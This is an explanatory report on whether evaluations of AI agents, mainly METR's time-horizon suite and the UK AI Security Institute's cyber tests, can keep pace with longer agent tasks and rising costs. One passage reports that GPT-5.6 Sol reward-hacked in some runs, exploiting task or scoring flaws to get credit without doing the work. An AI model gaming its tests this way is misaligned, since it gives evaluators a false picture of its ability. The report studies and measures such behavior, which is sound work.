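# Can evaluations keep pace with the lengthening tasks of AI agents?

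## What are a task horizon and an evaluation horizon, and what would keeping pace mean?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that carries out a task in many steps instead of giving a single answer. Software called a harness gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser, returns the result of each action, and limits how much time and text the model can use. An agent fixing a broken program can read the code, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again, until it finishes or reaches a limit.

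Companies that build agents use evaluations to find out what the agents can do, as do the governments and researchers who monitor those companies. An evaluation needs a task suite, which is a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, and a number of runs, each of which is one attempt by the agent at one task. The results affect safety as well as sales, because many leading developers have committed to choosing a model's safeguards based on its measured capabilities. Those commitments depend on tests that an agent can still fail. Agents now complete work that takes a skilled person many hours, and the length of that work grows every few months, so evaluators have to lengthen their tests or find a substitute for long ones.

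The usual unit for the length of AI agents' tasks comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for potentially dangerous capabilities.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Researchers long lacked a single scale for AI progress over many years. David Rein, a METR researcher, explained why to Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The tasks in any one benchmark tend to be similarly difficult, so models go from failing most of them to solving most of them, and researchers then had to judge by impression how the next benchmark compared with the last. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a common scale, the time a person with the right skills needs for a task. METR's announcement of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), explains that the researchers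 chose length because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the knowledge needed for any single step.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software, with lengths from one second to 30 hours. In one of the shortest, the agent picks the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. In a task of about an hour it writes a program that converts data from one format to another, and in an eight-hour task it tries to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. Each timed attempt is a human baseline, and the geometric mean of the successful ones (an average that keeps one very slow person from dominating) gives the task its length. Agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers counted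 every run as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to each agent's successes against the logarithm of human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task of length t, and b determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks grow longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the length at which p(t) equals 0.5. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, so the 80% horizon is the length at which p(t) equals 0.8. Equivalently, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^b, which is easier to use in calculations.

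In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. At 27 minutes the odds of success are 0.8 to 0.2, which is 4, so (289/27)^b = 4 and b = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. On this curve, the model has a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour task, and each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

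Newer models have far surpassed these figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reads an 80% horizon of about four hours from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. That is roughly nine times the value for Opus 4.5, although METR enlarged its task suite between the two measurements.

The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 was nearly eleven times shorter than its 50% horizon, compared with four to six times shorter for the models that Kwa and colleagues measured. The success rate of an agent with such a wide gap falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it completes some very long tasks and still fails some short ones. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded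 on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

The formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that the relation is close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore far easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon falls in the flat stretch, where a small change in success rate can shift the 80% horizon a long way.

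Human times are uncertain too. METR's method ignores failed human attempts, although a skilled person's failure is some evidence that a task is long. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took these failures into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues likewise had more confidence in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any particular model. The re-analysis could not rule out that METR's stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time.

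### Human time and clock time

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Much of the time saved comes from taking fewer actions, since an agent often writes in one go the code that a person would build up by trial. An agent four times as fast as a person would finish a 16-hour task in four hours. METR does not publish exact durations for agents because they vary with the harness and with the company that runs the model.

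METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because many people, or many copies of an agent, could divide them up. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

Task ratings are also based on how long the work takes someone new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task rated at 16 hours might take its maintainer between one and three hours. The kind of work matters as much. A follow-up using the same method found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly.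 A horizon therefore describes an agent's performance on a particular set of tasks, relative to a particular group of people. Calling something "a 16-hour agent" leaves out most of what one would need to predict its performance in an office.

### What a doubling time means

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If the horizon is h₀ today and the doubling time is D days, then after d days it is h₀ × 2^(d/D).

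If a suite gives reliable estimates up to 16 hours and the best agent has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, as Opus 4.5 does, the gap is a factor of 3.3, or 1.7 doublings. With a doubling time of 207 days, agents would close it in just under a year. But growth has sped up. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. At the faster rate, agents would close the gap in a little over six months. They actually took less than five. METR posted the Opus 4.5 figure on December 19, 2025, and when it added Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

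### The evaluation horizon

The evaluation horizon is the longest task length, in skilled-human time, at which a given set of tests can still estimate an agent's success rate with useful precision. It stays the same until somebody builds more or better tasks, while agents' time horizons can rise with every new model.

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, evaluators need tasks on which it mostly succeeds and tasks on which it mostly fails. If an agent solves everything in the suite, each increase in the estimated horizon h makes the curve fit the results better, so no finite value is best. The suite then gives only a lower bound on the agent's ability, and evaluators call it saturated. Estimates become imprecise well before that point. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours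 25 minutes. One of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that such intervals had widened as the suite neared saturation.

A few very long tasks do not extend the evaluation horizon by much. The original suite contained tasks of up to 30 hours, but most of the tasks used to estimate horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. The longer tasks had the least certain times, because most were estimated rather than measured by timing a person. For its evaluation horizon to reach a given length, a suite needs enough varied tasks of about that length, with trustworthy times. Agents must also fail some of those tasks because they lack the ability, not because a test is broken.

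How much precision is useful depends on the purpose. An error by a factor of two matters little for a trend that spans seconds to hours, but it can decide whether a single model falls above or below a safety threshold. The success rate matters as well. A model whose 50% horizon is beyond the reach of the suite can have an 80% horizon of four hours, well within it. That figure is only partly reliable, because the formula has just two parameters, so gains on the hardest tasks tilt the whole curve and can even lower the 80% horizon. A 99% horizon is hard to measure because it requires so many tasks. The same METR author estimated that an evaluator would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of lengths, with errors in well under 1% of them.

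METR has responded by building longer tasks. Its latest update, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the first suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarized MIT Technology Review's coverage.

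### Three tests of keeping pace

A suite keeps pace in length if its evaluation horizon is longer than the time horizon of the best agents, at the success rate the decision requires. Because agents' horizons grow exponentially, a suite whose horizon grows by a fixed number of hours each year will eventually fall behind, however long it was at first. Some decisions require a shorter evaluation horizon than others. Suppose a developer's safety rule takes effect when agents can do a week's work alone. A suite of 16-hour tasks can show that agents haven't reached that point as long as they fail most of the tasks, provided that longer tasks are harder. Once agents pass most of them, the evaluator can no longer rule out that they can do a week's work.

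Keeping pace would require the cost of evaluating each new model to stay within what somebody will pay. Longer tasks take more human time and more computing for the agents. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The same hours would cover about 15 attempts at tasks that take one working month (167 hours). Evaluators can use fewer attempts or replace them with estimates, but they then lose some of the precision that defines the evaluation horizon.

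**Timeliness.** An evaluation result also has to arrive while it is still useful. It is needed by the launch date for a decision about release, and earlier still for a decision about use inside the developer's own company. As a guide for the public to what AI can do, it loses most of its value when a stronger successor arrives. METR needs at least one to two weeks of calendar time to evaluate a model on existing tasks, and it does not evaluate every model. After the May 2026 update, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

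An evaluator can usually meet one of these requirements at the expense of another. Month-long tasks would again be long enough to find an agent's limits, but people and agents would need longer to finish them, and a newer model might be released first. A suite of one-hour tasks would be cheap and produce results in time for the launch, but it would not show the limits of an agent that solves nearly all of the tasks.

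## How long a task can current evaluations still measure?

METR's task suite ran short of hard tasks twice in five months. In December 2025, the upper bound on its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times the estimate itself. METR enlarged the suite the next month, but by May 2026 it was warning readers not to rely on measurements above 16 hours.

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR released the enlarged suite in January 2026 as Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, its existing collection of software tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human completion time of another 53. The removals and changes mostly dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, and loopholes that let an agent score without doing the work. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

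METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks (16%), compared with six of the 14 long tasks in the old suite (43%). For the rest, METR relies on experts' estimates or on the time that quality testers needed. An error in those estimates directly affects the horizon. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. A model measured at 12 hours could then have a true horizon of 5 hours or 28 hours.

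The added long tasks made the estimates more precise at first. METR estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on the new suite, and the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR wrote in the same announcement that even the new suite had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do.

Changing the tasks also changed the apparent speed of progress. When METR measured 14 models again on the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR had also changed the software it used to run the tests, but horizons differed little when it ran the same tasks on both systems. It concluded that the new tasks probably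 have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Replacing this suite could shift the trend again, so a change in the doubling time after an update is weak evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down.

### Why the interval widens

In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's successor to Opus 4.5, to its chart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the estimate as about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. METR's measurements on the enlarged suite show how the uncertainty grew as models approached the top of it:

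| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | none | none |

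An ordinary benchmark saturates differently. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 that covers subjects from history to computer science, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. According to Lee, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A time horizon has no maximum. When a model starts to solve the longest tasks, its estimated time horizon can keep rising, but without even longer tasks, the test can't set an upper bound on it.

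The formula for the fitted curve shows why. Solved for the horizon, it reads

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b)

where p is again the success rate on tasks of length t, and b is about 0.58 for Opus 4.5. When an agent completes half of the tasks at some length, an error of one percentage point in its success rate shifts the estimated horizon by about 7%. When it completes 90% of them, the same error shifts the horizon by 22%, and at 95% by about 50%. Tasks that an agent nearly always completes therefore say little about where its limit lies.

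The same formula shows how long the tasks have to be. It predicts that Opus 4.5 will succeed a quarter of the time on tasks that take people about 35 hours, which is 6.6 times its horizon. The longest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours, so even when Opus 4.5 came out, the suite had no task on which its predicted success rate was as low as a quarter.

METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Its width depends on how much the few informative tasks vary between draws. A METR staff member's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours. Opus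 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

Drawing 19 tasks at random from these 19, with repeats allowed, gives five never-solved tasks on average and between two and nine in 96% of draws. With nine, the curve drops steeply at the long end and the horizon falls among the eight-hour tasks, while with two, the curve barely drops and the horizon falls beyond any task METR has. This is a simplification, because METR's real procedure uses the whole suite, but the five failures matter in the same way there.

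Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee that if METR added or removed one task, it might measure Opus 4.6 at eight hours or at 20, instead of the 14 and a half hours he remembered. Becker's colleague David Rein wrote that when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it".

Becker's figure seems to be METR's first estimate, from February. METR's update log says the group corrected a mistake in its regularization on March 3. By April, the published estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Regularization is a penalty in the curve fitting that keeps the parameters from becoming extreme. The results outweigh the penalty when an agent fails often, but the penalty strongly influences the curve when failures are rare, so a mistake in it affects the strongest models most.

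Lee concluded that Opus 4.6 was certainly better than its predecessors, but that nobody could say by how much. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been real or a statistical artifact.

### Past the end of the suite

For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR's scale can't distinguish between models past that point, even if one can do a week's work and the other a month's.

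METR's June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a second problem. The model cheated in some runs by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring to get credit for a success without doing the work. METR looks for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review each flagged run and settle its score. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the reviewers treated the runs in which it cheated.

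The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 24, or about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 110 days, that is more than 16 months of progress, and it comes from a choice about scoring. The success rates behind the figures differ much less. On a curve as shallow as that of Opus 4.5, a horizon of 11.3 hours means a 45% chance of success on a 16-hour task, 71 hours means 70%, and 270 hours means 84%. The formula converts the gap between 45% and 84% into a gap between a day and a half of work and almost seven weeks.

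No way of scoring a cheating run is clearly right. Scoring it as a failure makes sense if the agent cheated because it could not do the task, but understates the agent's ability if it took a shortcut on work it could have done honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the agent with something it has not shown. Excluding the cheating runs gives a result in between, but assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. The choice would matter less if the suite had many long tasks, because METR could drop or repair the ones that agents exploit. The suite has 31 long tasks, and METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, so only the lowest of the three figures falls within the range it can measure.

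The 80% horizon, about four hours for Mythos Preview, is still within the suite's range, so evaluators can keep using Time Horizon 1.1 to measure the length of tasks a model can do reliably. The 50% horizon matters more for danger, because someone who can run an agent several times needs it to succeed only once.

### The UK cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before and after release, reached a similar limit. One of its tests is a simulated corporate network on which an agent has to complete a 32-step attack in sequence. The Institute estimates that the whole attack would take an expert 20 hours. That makes it one of the longest single tests that any evaluator has described, and a little longer than the 16 hours at which METR stops trusting its own suite.

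An AI agent first completed it in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it that month, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. Transformer judged GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview at this kind of work, if slightly worse. On May 8, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Within about five weeks, agents had reached the limits of what both suites could measure, although the two bodies had built them separately and for different purposes.

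The Institute's design has an advantage over a set of separate pass-or-fail tasks because it can rank models that all fail to finish. An agent that stops after 10 of the 32 steps has done measurably less than one that stops after 25. A single long test like this stays useful for a long time as models improve, but once several models finish it, the evaluator can only compare how often or how quickly they do so.

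Completing a test once is also a weaker result than a 50% horizon. An agent that finishes a 20-hour simulation in one attempt out of five has shown it can do the task, but its horizon on similar tasks could still be well under 20 hours. The 20-hour figure is an estimate for one scenario, so it is less certain than METR's average over many tasks, some of them timed.

The network simulation is one part of a larger program. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models are improving rapidly on its cyber, autonomy, chemistry and biology tasks, with each result drawn from a representative subset of the full suite. The cyber work is the most informative for testing task length because a long attack is hard to split among many agents. Each step depends on what earlier steps uncovered, a property METR also looks for in its long tasks.

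### METR's November update

The revision that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20, 2026 added much longer tasks to the suite. Newsroom America describes their length as estimated, so METR now relies on estimates even more than it did in Time Horizon 1.1, where it had human completion times for one long task in six.

On tasks whose answers a program can check, the trend remained exponential. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* gives a doubling time of 110 days (3.6 months), which is between the two figures from Time Horizon 1.1, 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024.

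A suite with much longer tasks has a higher ceiling only if the longer tasks are also harder for agents. Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder. If the same is true of tasks that take days or weeks, an agent that can do the shorter ones could also do the longer ones, and adding them would not raise the ceiling. There are signs of this. The METR staff member's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, cites agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a computer can run) and moved a very large game to another system. People would need many weeks or months for such work. The results were imperfect, but far better than the agents' measured horizons of several hours would suggest.

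Those projects all have an exact specification. A compiler either translates a test program correctly or it doesn't, and the agent can check thousands of cases by itself and fix what fails. Such work takes a person a long time because there is so much of it. Fithian recommended that researchers read time horizons together with diagnostic plots when suites grow to include longer tasks, and METR's update has an appendix of time horizon diagnostics.

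METR also added tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are meant to resemble the parts of AI research that depend on judgment, such as deciding what is worth testing or whether an argument is sound.

The models had still improved. METR rated the newest ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably lower than what they would want to use themselves. A change of one or two grades in a year is hard to convert into a rate of progress. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.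 Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

The difference between the two kinds of task probably comes from how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is adjusted toward the attempts that succeed, works best where a computer can check each attempt, which is why it has brought such large gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to show. Evaluators and developers both want automatic checking because it is fast and does not need an expert's time. The easiest tests to build are therefore concentrated in the areas where agents improve fastest, so they are the first to become too easy.

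The update could not have covered every leading model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, so the update could have included the last two only if METR had access to them before their release.

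### How much reach is left

Current tests have the shortest reach for software tasks that are self-contained and exactly specified. Time Horizon 1.1 gives a usable 50% horizon up to 16 hours, and agents passed that in the spring of 2026. Estimates for newer models come from extrapolation. Naam cites one by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index of model ability to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such conversions rely on a rule of thumb drawn from models that METR has measured, among which a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Nobody can check whether the rule still holds for models beyond the suite's range, which are the models people need it for.

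If 35 hours is roughly right as a 50% horizon and the agent's curve is as shallow as that of Opus 4.5, the formula implies that the agent would still succeed a quarter of the time on tasks of about 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks. A suite would need a good number of tasks around that length to put an upper bound on such an agent's horizon. It would not stay useful for long, because each doubling in task length gains 3.6 months at the current pace. If METR had a suite that was reliable up to 160 hours, or four working weeks, agents now at 30 to 40 hours would exceed that limit in seven to nine months.

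The METR staff member's post made a similar forecast early in the year. The writer no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of their 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and expected that the colleagues who build METR's tests might struggle to make new software tasks of the same type that could measure the true horizon. METR's November suite tries to address this problem with much longer tasks, which may restore some of the lost range. Whether they do depends on how often the newest agents fail them and how reliable the human completion times are, since most of those times are estimates.

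Current evaluations have more room to measure the 80% horizon. Naam finds that the 80% horizon implied by the Epoch index is 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures for real work, which puts it at about nine hours. That is still within the range of Time Horizon 1.1. Agents would reach 16 hours at this success rate in about three months, after less than one more doubling.

Current tests can still find the limits of agents on work that depends on judgment, even when the tasks are not very long. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks taken from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for its employees, although two of them lead its capabilities index. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone completed an estimated 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour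 research tasks, far below the share that a model with a 30-hour time horizon should complete on METR's tasks of that length.

These results show that agents have limits that a longer software task would not reveal. They do not establish an evaluation horizon, because a model can fail a one-hour judgment task as easily as a ten-hour one, and task length then explains little about the failure. A test that every model fails is also too hard to show which model is closest to passing, which is the opposite problem to a saturated test. METR's grades for evaluation design begin to address this, but a qualified person has to read and judge the work for each grade.

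Lee expects the problem to grow with length. A task of a few hours can be isolated from its surroundings with little loss. Work that lasts for weeks usually involves other people, and its goals change along the way. The people who asked for it may disagree afterward about whether it was done well, a difficulty employers also have in judging their staff. Evaluators who want tasks that long can either keep them self-contained, and measure something agents are already unusually good at, or make them realistic and give up automatic scoring.

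## What does a longer evaluation cost, and which costs grow fastest?

A longer evaluation costs more to build and to run. The evaluator pays once per suite for people to build the tasks and for others to attempt them as human baselines. The agents' computing, grading and repeated runs cost money again for every model.

Even costs that arise once per suite recur, because agents become too capable for existing suites to measure. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR was already calling for tasks longer than those it had added in January.

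### Building tasks and timing people

David Rein told Filan in September 2025 that creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of measuring time horizons. METR either writes a task from scratch or adapts work people have already done. Adapted tasks are more likely to resemble real jobs, but METR still has to fit them into its test software. Someone then has to check that the task is solvable and that the scoring works. Checking a 40-hour task by doing it once from start to finish takes a working week.

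Existing benchmarks also take work to run. Preparing a single one could take a person-week, so Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*) built shared software for running agents that cut the time to hours. That software needs upkeep. For example, one change to OpenAI's interface broke several harnesses.

Rein guessed from memory that the human baselines for METR's main collection of tasks cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly a few hundred thousand. At $150 an hour, the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the 2025 paper would cost about $380,000. That is more than Rein remembered, but he left out the baselines for RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR timed in a separate project.

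The cost of human baselines grows faster than the length of the tasks. Rein said longer tasks require people with more specialized skills, who charge more and still fail more often. METR uses only successful attempts to estimate a task's length, but it pays for the failed ones too. If half of all attempts fail after using the full time, three successful baselines take six attempts and cost twice as much as they would without failures. METR pays bonuses for success, but Rein noted that a bonus can also tempt people to abandon a hard task early and move on to one they expect to finish.

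### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks, each with three baselines, and a skilled person costs $150 an hour. METR (2026) assumed the same rate, according to The Decoder, when it introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which people are more cost-effective than agents. Suppose also that each agent attempts every task six times, as in METR's evaluations, and that one attempt costs a fraction c of what a person would charge for the same task. For tasks of L hours,

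baselines = 30 × 3 × L × $150

computing per model = 30 × 6 × L × $150 × c

| Task length | Baselines, once per suite | Computing per model, c = 3% | c = 10% | c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $108,000 | $6,480 | $21,600 | $108,000 |
| 40 hours | $540,000 | $32,400 | $108,000 | $540,000 |
| 160 hours | $2,160,000 | $129,600 | $432,000 | $2,160,000 |

Computing for one model costs 2c times as much as the baselines, regardless of task length or hourly wage. If c is 3%, the total computing cost exceeds the cost of the baselines at the 17th model. The two costs are equal after five models if c is 10%, and after one model if c is 50%.

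Few suites of long tasks last long enough to test 17 new models. METR added eight models to its chart between releasing Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 and warning in May about the suite's limit. With eight models, computing costs as much as baselines when an attempt costs 6.25% of the human price. METR also remeasured 14 earlier models, which brings the total to about 22 sets of runs, and computing then costs more than baselines when an attempt costs a little over 2% of the human price. For 40-hour tasks and c = 3%, the 22 sets cost about $713,000, compared with $540,000 for the baselines. The older models' runs probably cost less than this estimate assumes, since many of them give up or go wrong early in a long task.

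The 3% is an assumption, since Rein's account gives only an upper limit. METR let agents use about 8 million tokens (words or parts of words) per run, and he said this was "at least one order of magnitude cheaper" than paying an expert for the longer tasks in the 2025 suite. That makes c 10% or less for tasks of several hours, though he had no exact figures and expected very long tasks to become expensive.

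The baseline column describes what full timing would cost. METR spends less, because it estimates the length of most of its long tasks.

### What published evaluations cost

Actual costs are easiest to find for suites of short tasks. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, and used 2.5 billion tokens, an average of 115,000 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (March 2026) reports a total of about $46,000 after the leaderboard had grown, and a median cost of about $800 to run one agent on eight of the benchmarks.

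*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 survey on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives prices for three suites of longer tasks. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. In MLE-bench, released in 2024, an agent gets 24 hours for each of 75 data science competitions. RE-Bench, also from 2024, has seven research engineering environments with a limit of eight hours each.

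| Suite | What one evaluation covers | Cost | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, one run per task | about $40,000 | $1.84 |
| PaperBench | 1 agent, 20 papers | about $9,500, including $1,320 for grading | $475 |
| MLE-bench | 1 agent, 75 competitions | about $5,500 | $73 |
| RE-Bench | 1 agent, 7 environments, processors only | $140 to $840 | $20 to $120 |

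The prices of the last three suites are for one run at 2026 processor rates, and the PaperBench and MLE-bench figures include fees for OpenAI's o1 models, which have long been out of date. Current models differ in price per token and in how many tokens they use, so a new evaluation could cost much more or less.

An attempt at one of the longer tasks costs tens to hundreds of times as much as an average run on the leaderboard. In MLE-bench and RE-Bench, part of the cost is time on specialized processors, because the agents train models of their own. A token budget doesn't limit that part, and a cheaper language model doesn't reduce it. Human experts cost more than the processors. At eight hours each and $150 an hour, the 71 expert attempts behind RE-Bench would come to about $85,000, at least a hundred times the processor cost of one pass by an agent.

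The choice of model and harness can affect an evaluation's cost more than the choice of benchmark. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Hugging Face reports that on one web navigation benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 got 40% of tasks right, while another that cost $171 got 42%. Evaluators looking for the best possible performance often can't tell in advance which expensive setup is worth its price, so they have to pay for several.

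Grading is cheap as long as a program can do it. PaperBench breaks its 20 papers into 8,316 criteria, and a small model, o3-mini, judges an agent's work for $66 a paper. The larger o1 would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 for the whole suite, about twice the roughly $8,000 that the runs cost. Human grading costs more than computing for short runs, but not always for long ones. In the worked example, an expert who spent one hour on each of the 180 runs would cost $27,000 per model, nearly as much as the computing for 40-hour tasks at 3%.

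OpenAI built a cheaper version of PaperBench that skips running the agent's code. It halves the cost of the runs and cuts grading to $10 a paper, but no longer checks whether the replication works.

### Repeated runs

The $40,000 spent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paid for one attempt by each agent at each task. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts would cost about $320,000, and eight runs of PaperBench would cost more than $75,000 for one agent.

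Evaluators repeat runs because one run is weak evidence of reliability. On τ-bench, a test of customer service, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If it had an independent 60% chance of success on every run of every task, it would succeed in all eight less than 2% of the time. The agent therefore does some tasks dependably, but a single run can't show which ones.

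Repeated runs do less to improve the accuracy of a time horizon, because much of the error comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks and, as with GPT-5 near its horizon, the agent always solves a third of them, never solves a third and solves the rest about half the time. With one run per task, the standard error of the overall success rate is 9.1 percentage points. Six runs per task reduce it to 7.8 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 7.5.

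In the worked example, running 42 tasks once each gives the same accuracy as running the original 30 tasks six times each. Baselines for the twelve extra 40-hour tasks cost $216,000, while five more runs of the original 30 cost $27,000 per model. Repeating runs is therefore cheaper until the suite has been used to evaluate about eight models, after which adding tasks is cheaper. Including the cost of building the extra tasks would raise that number.

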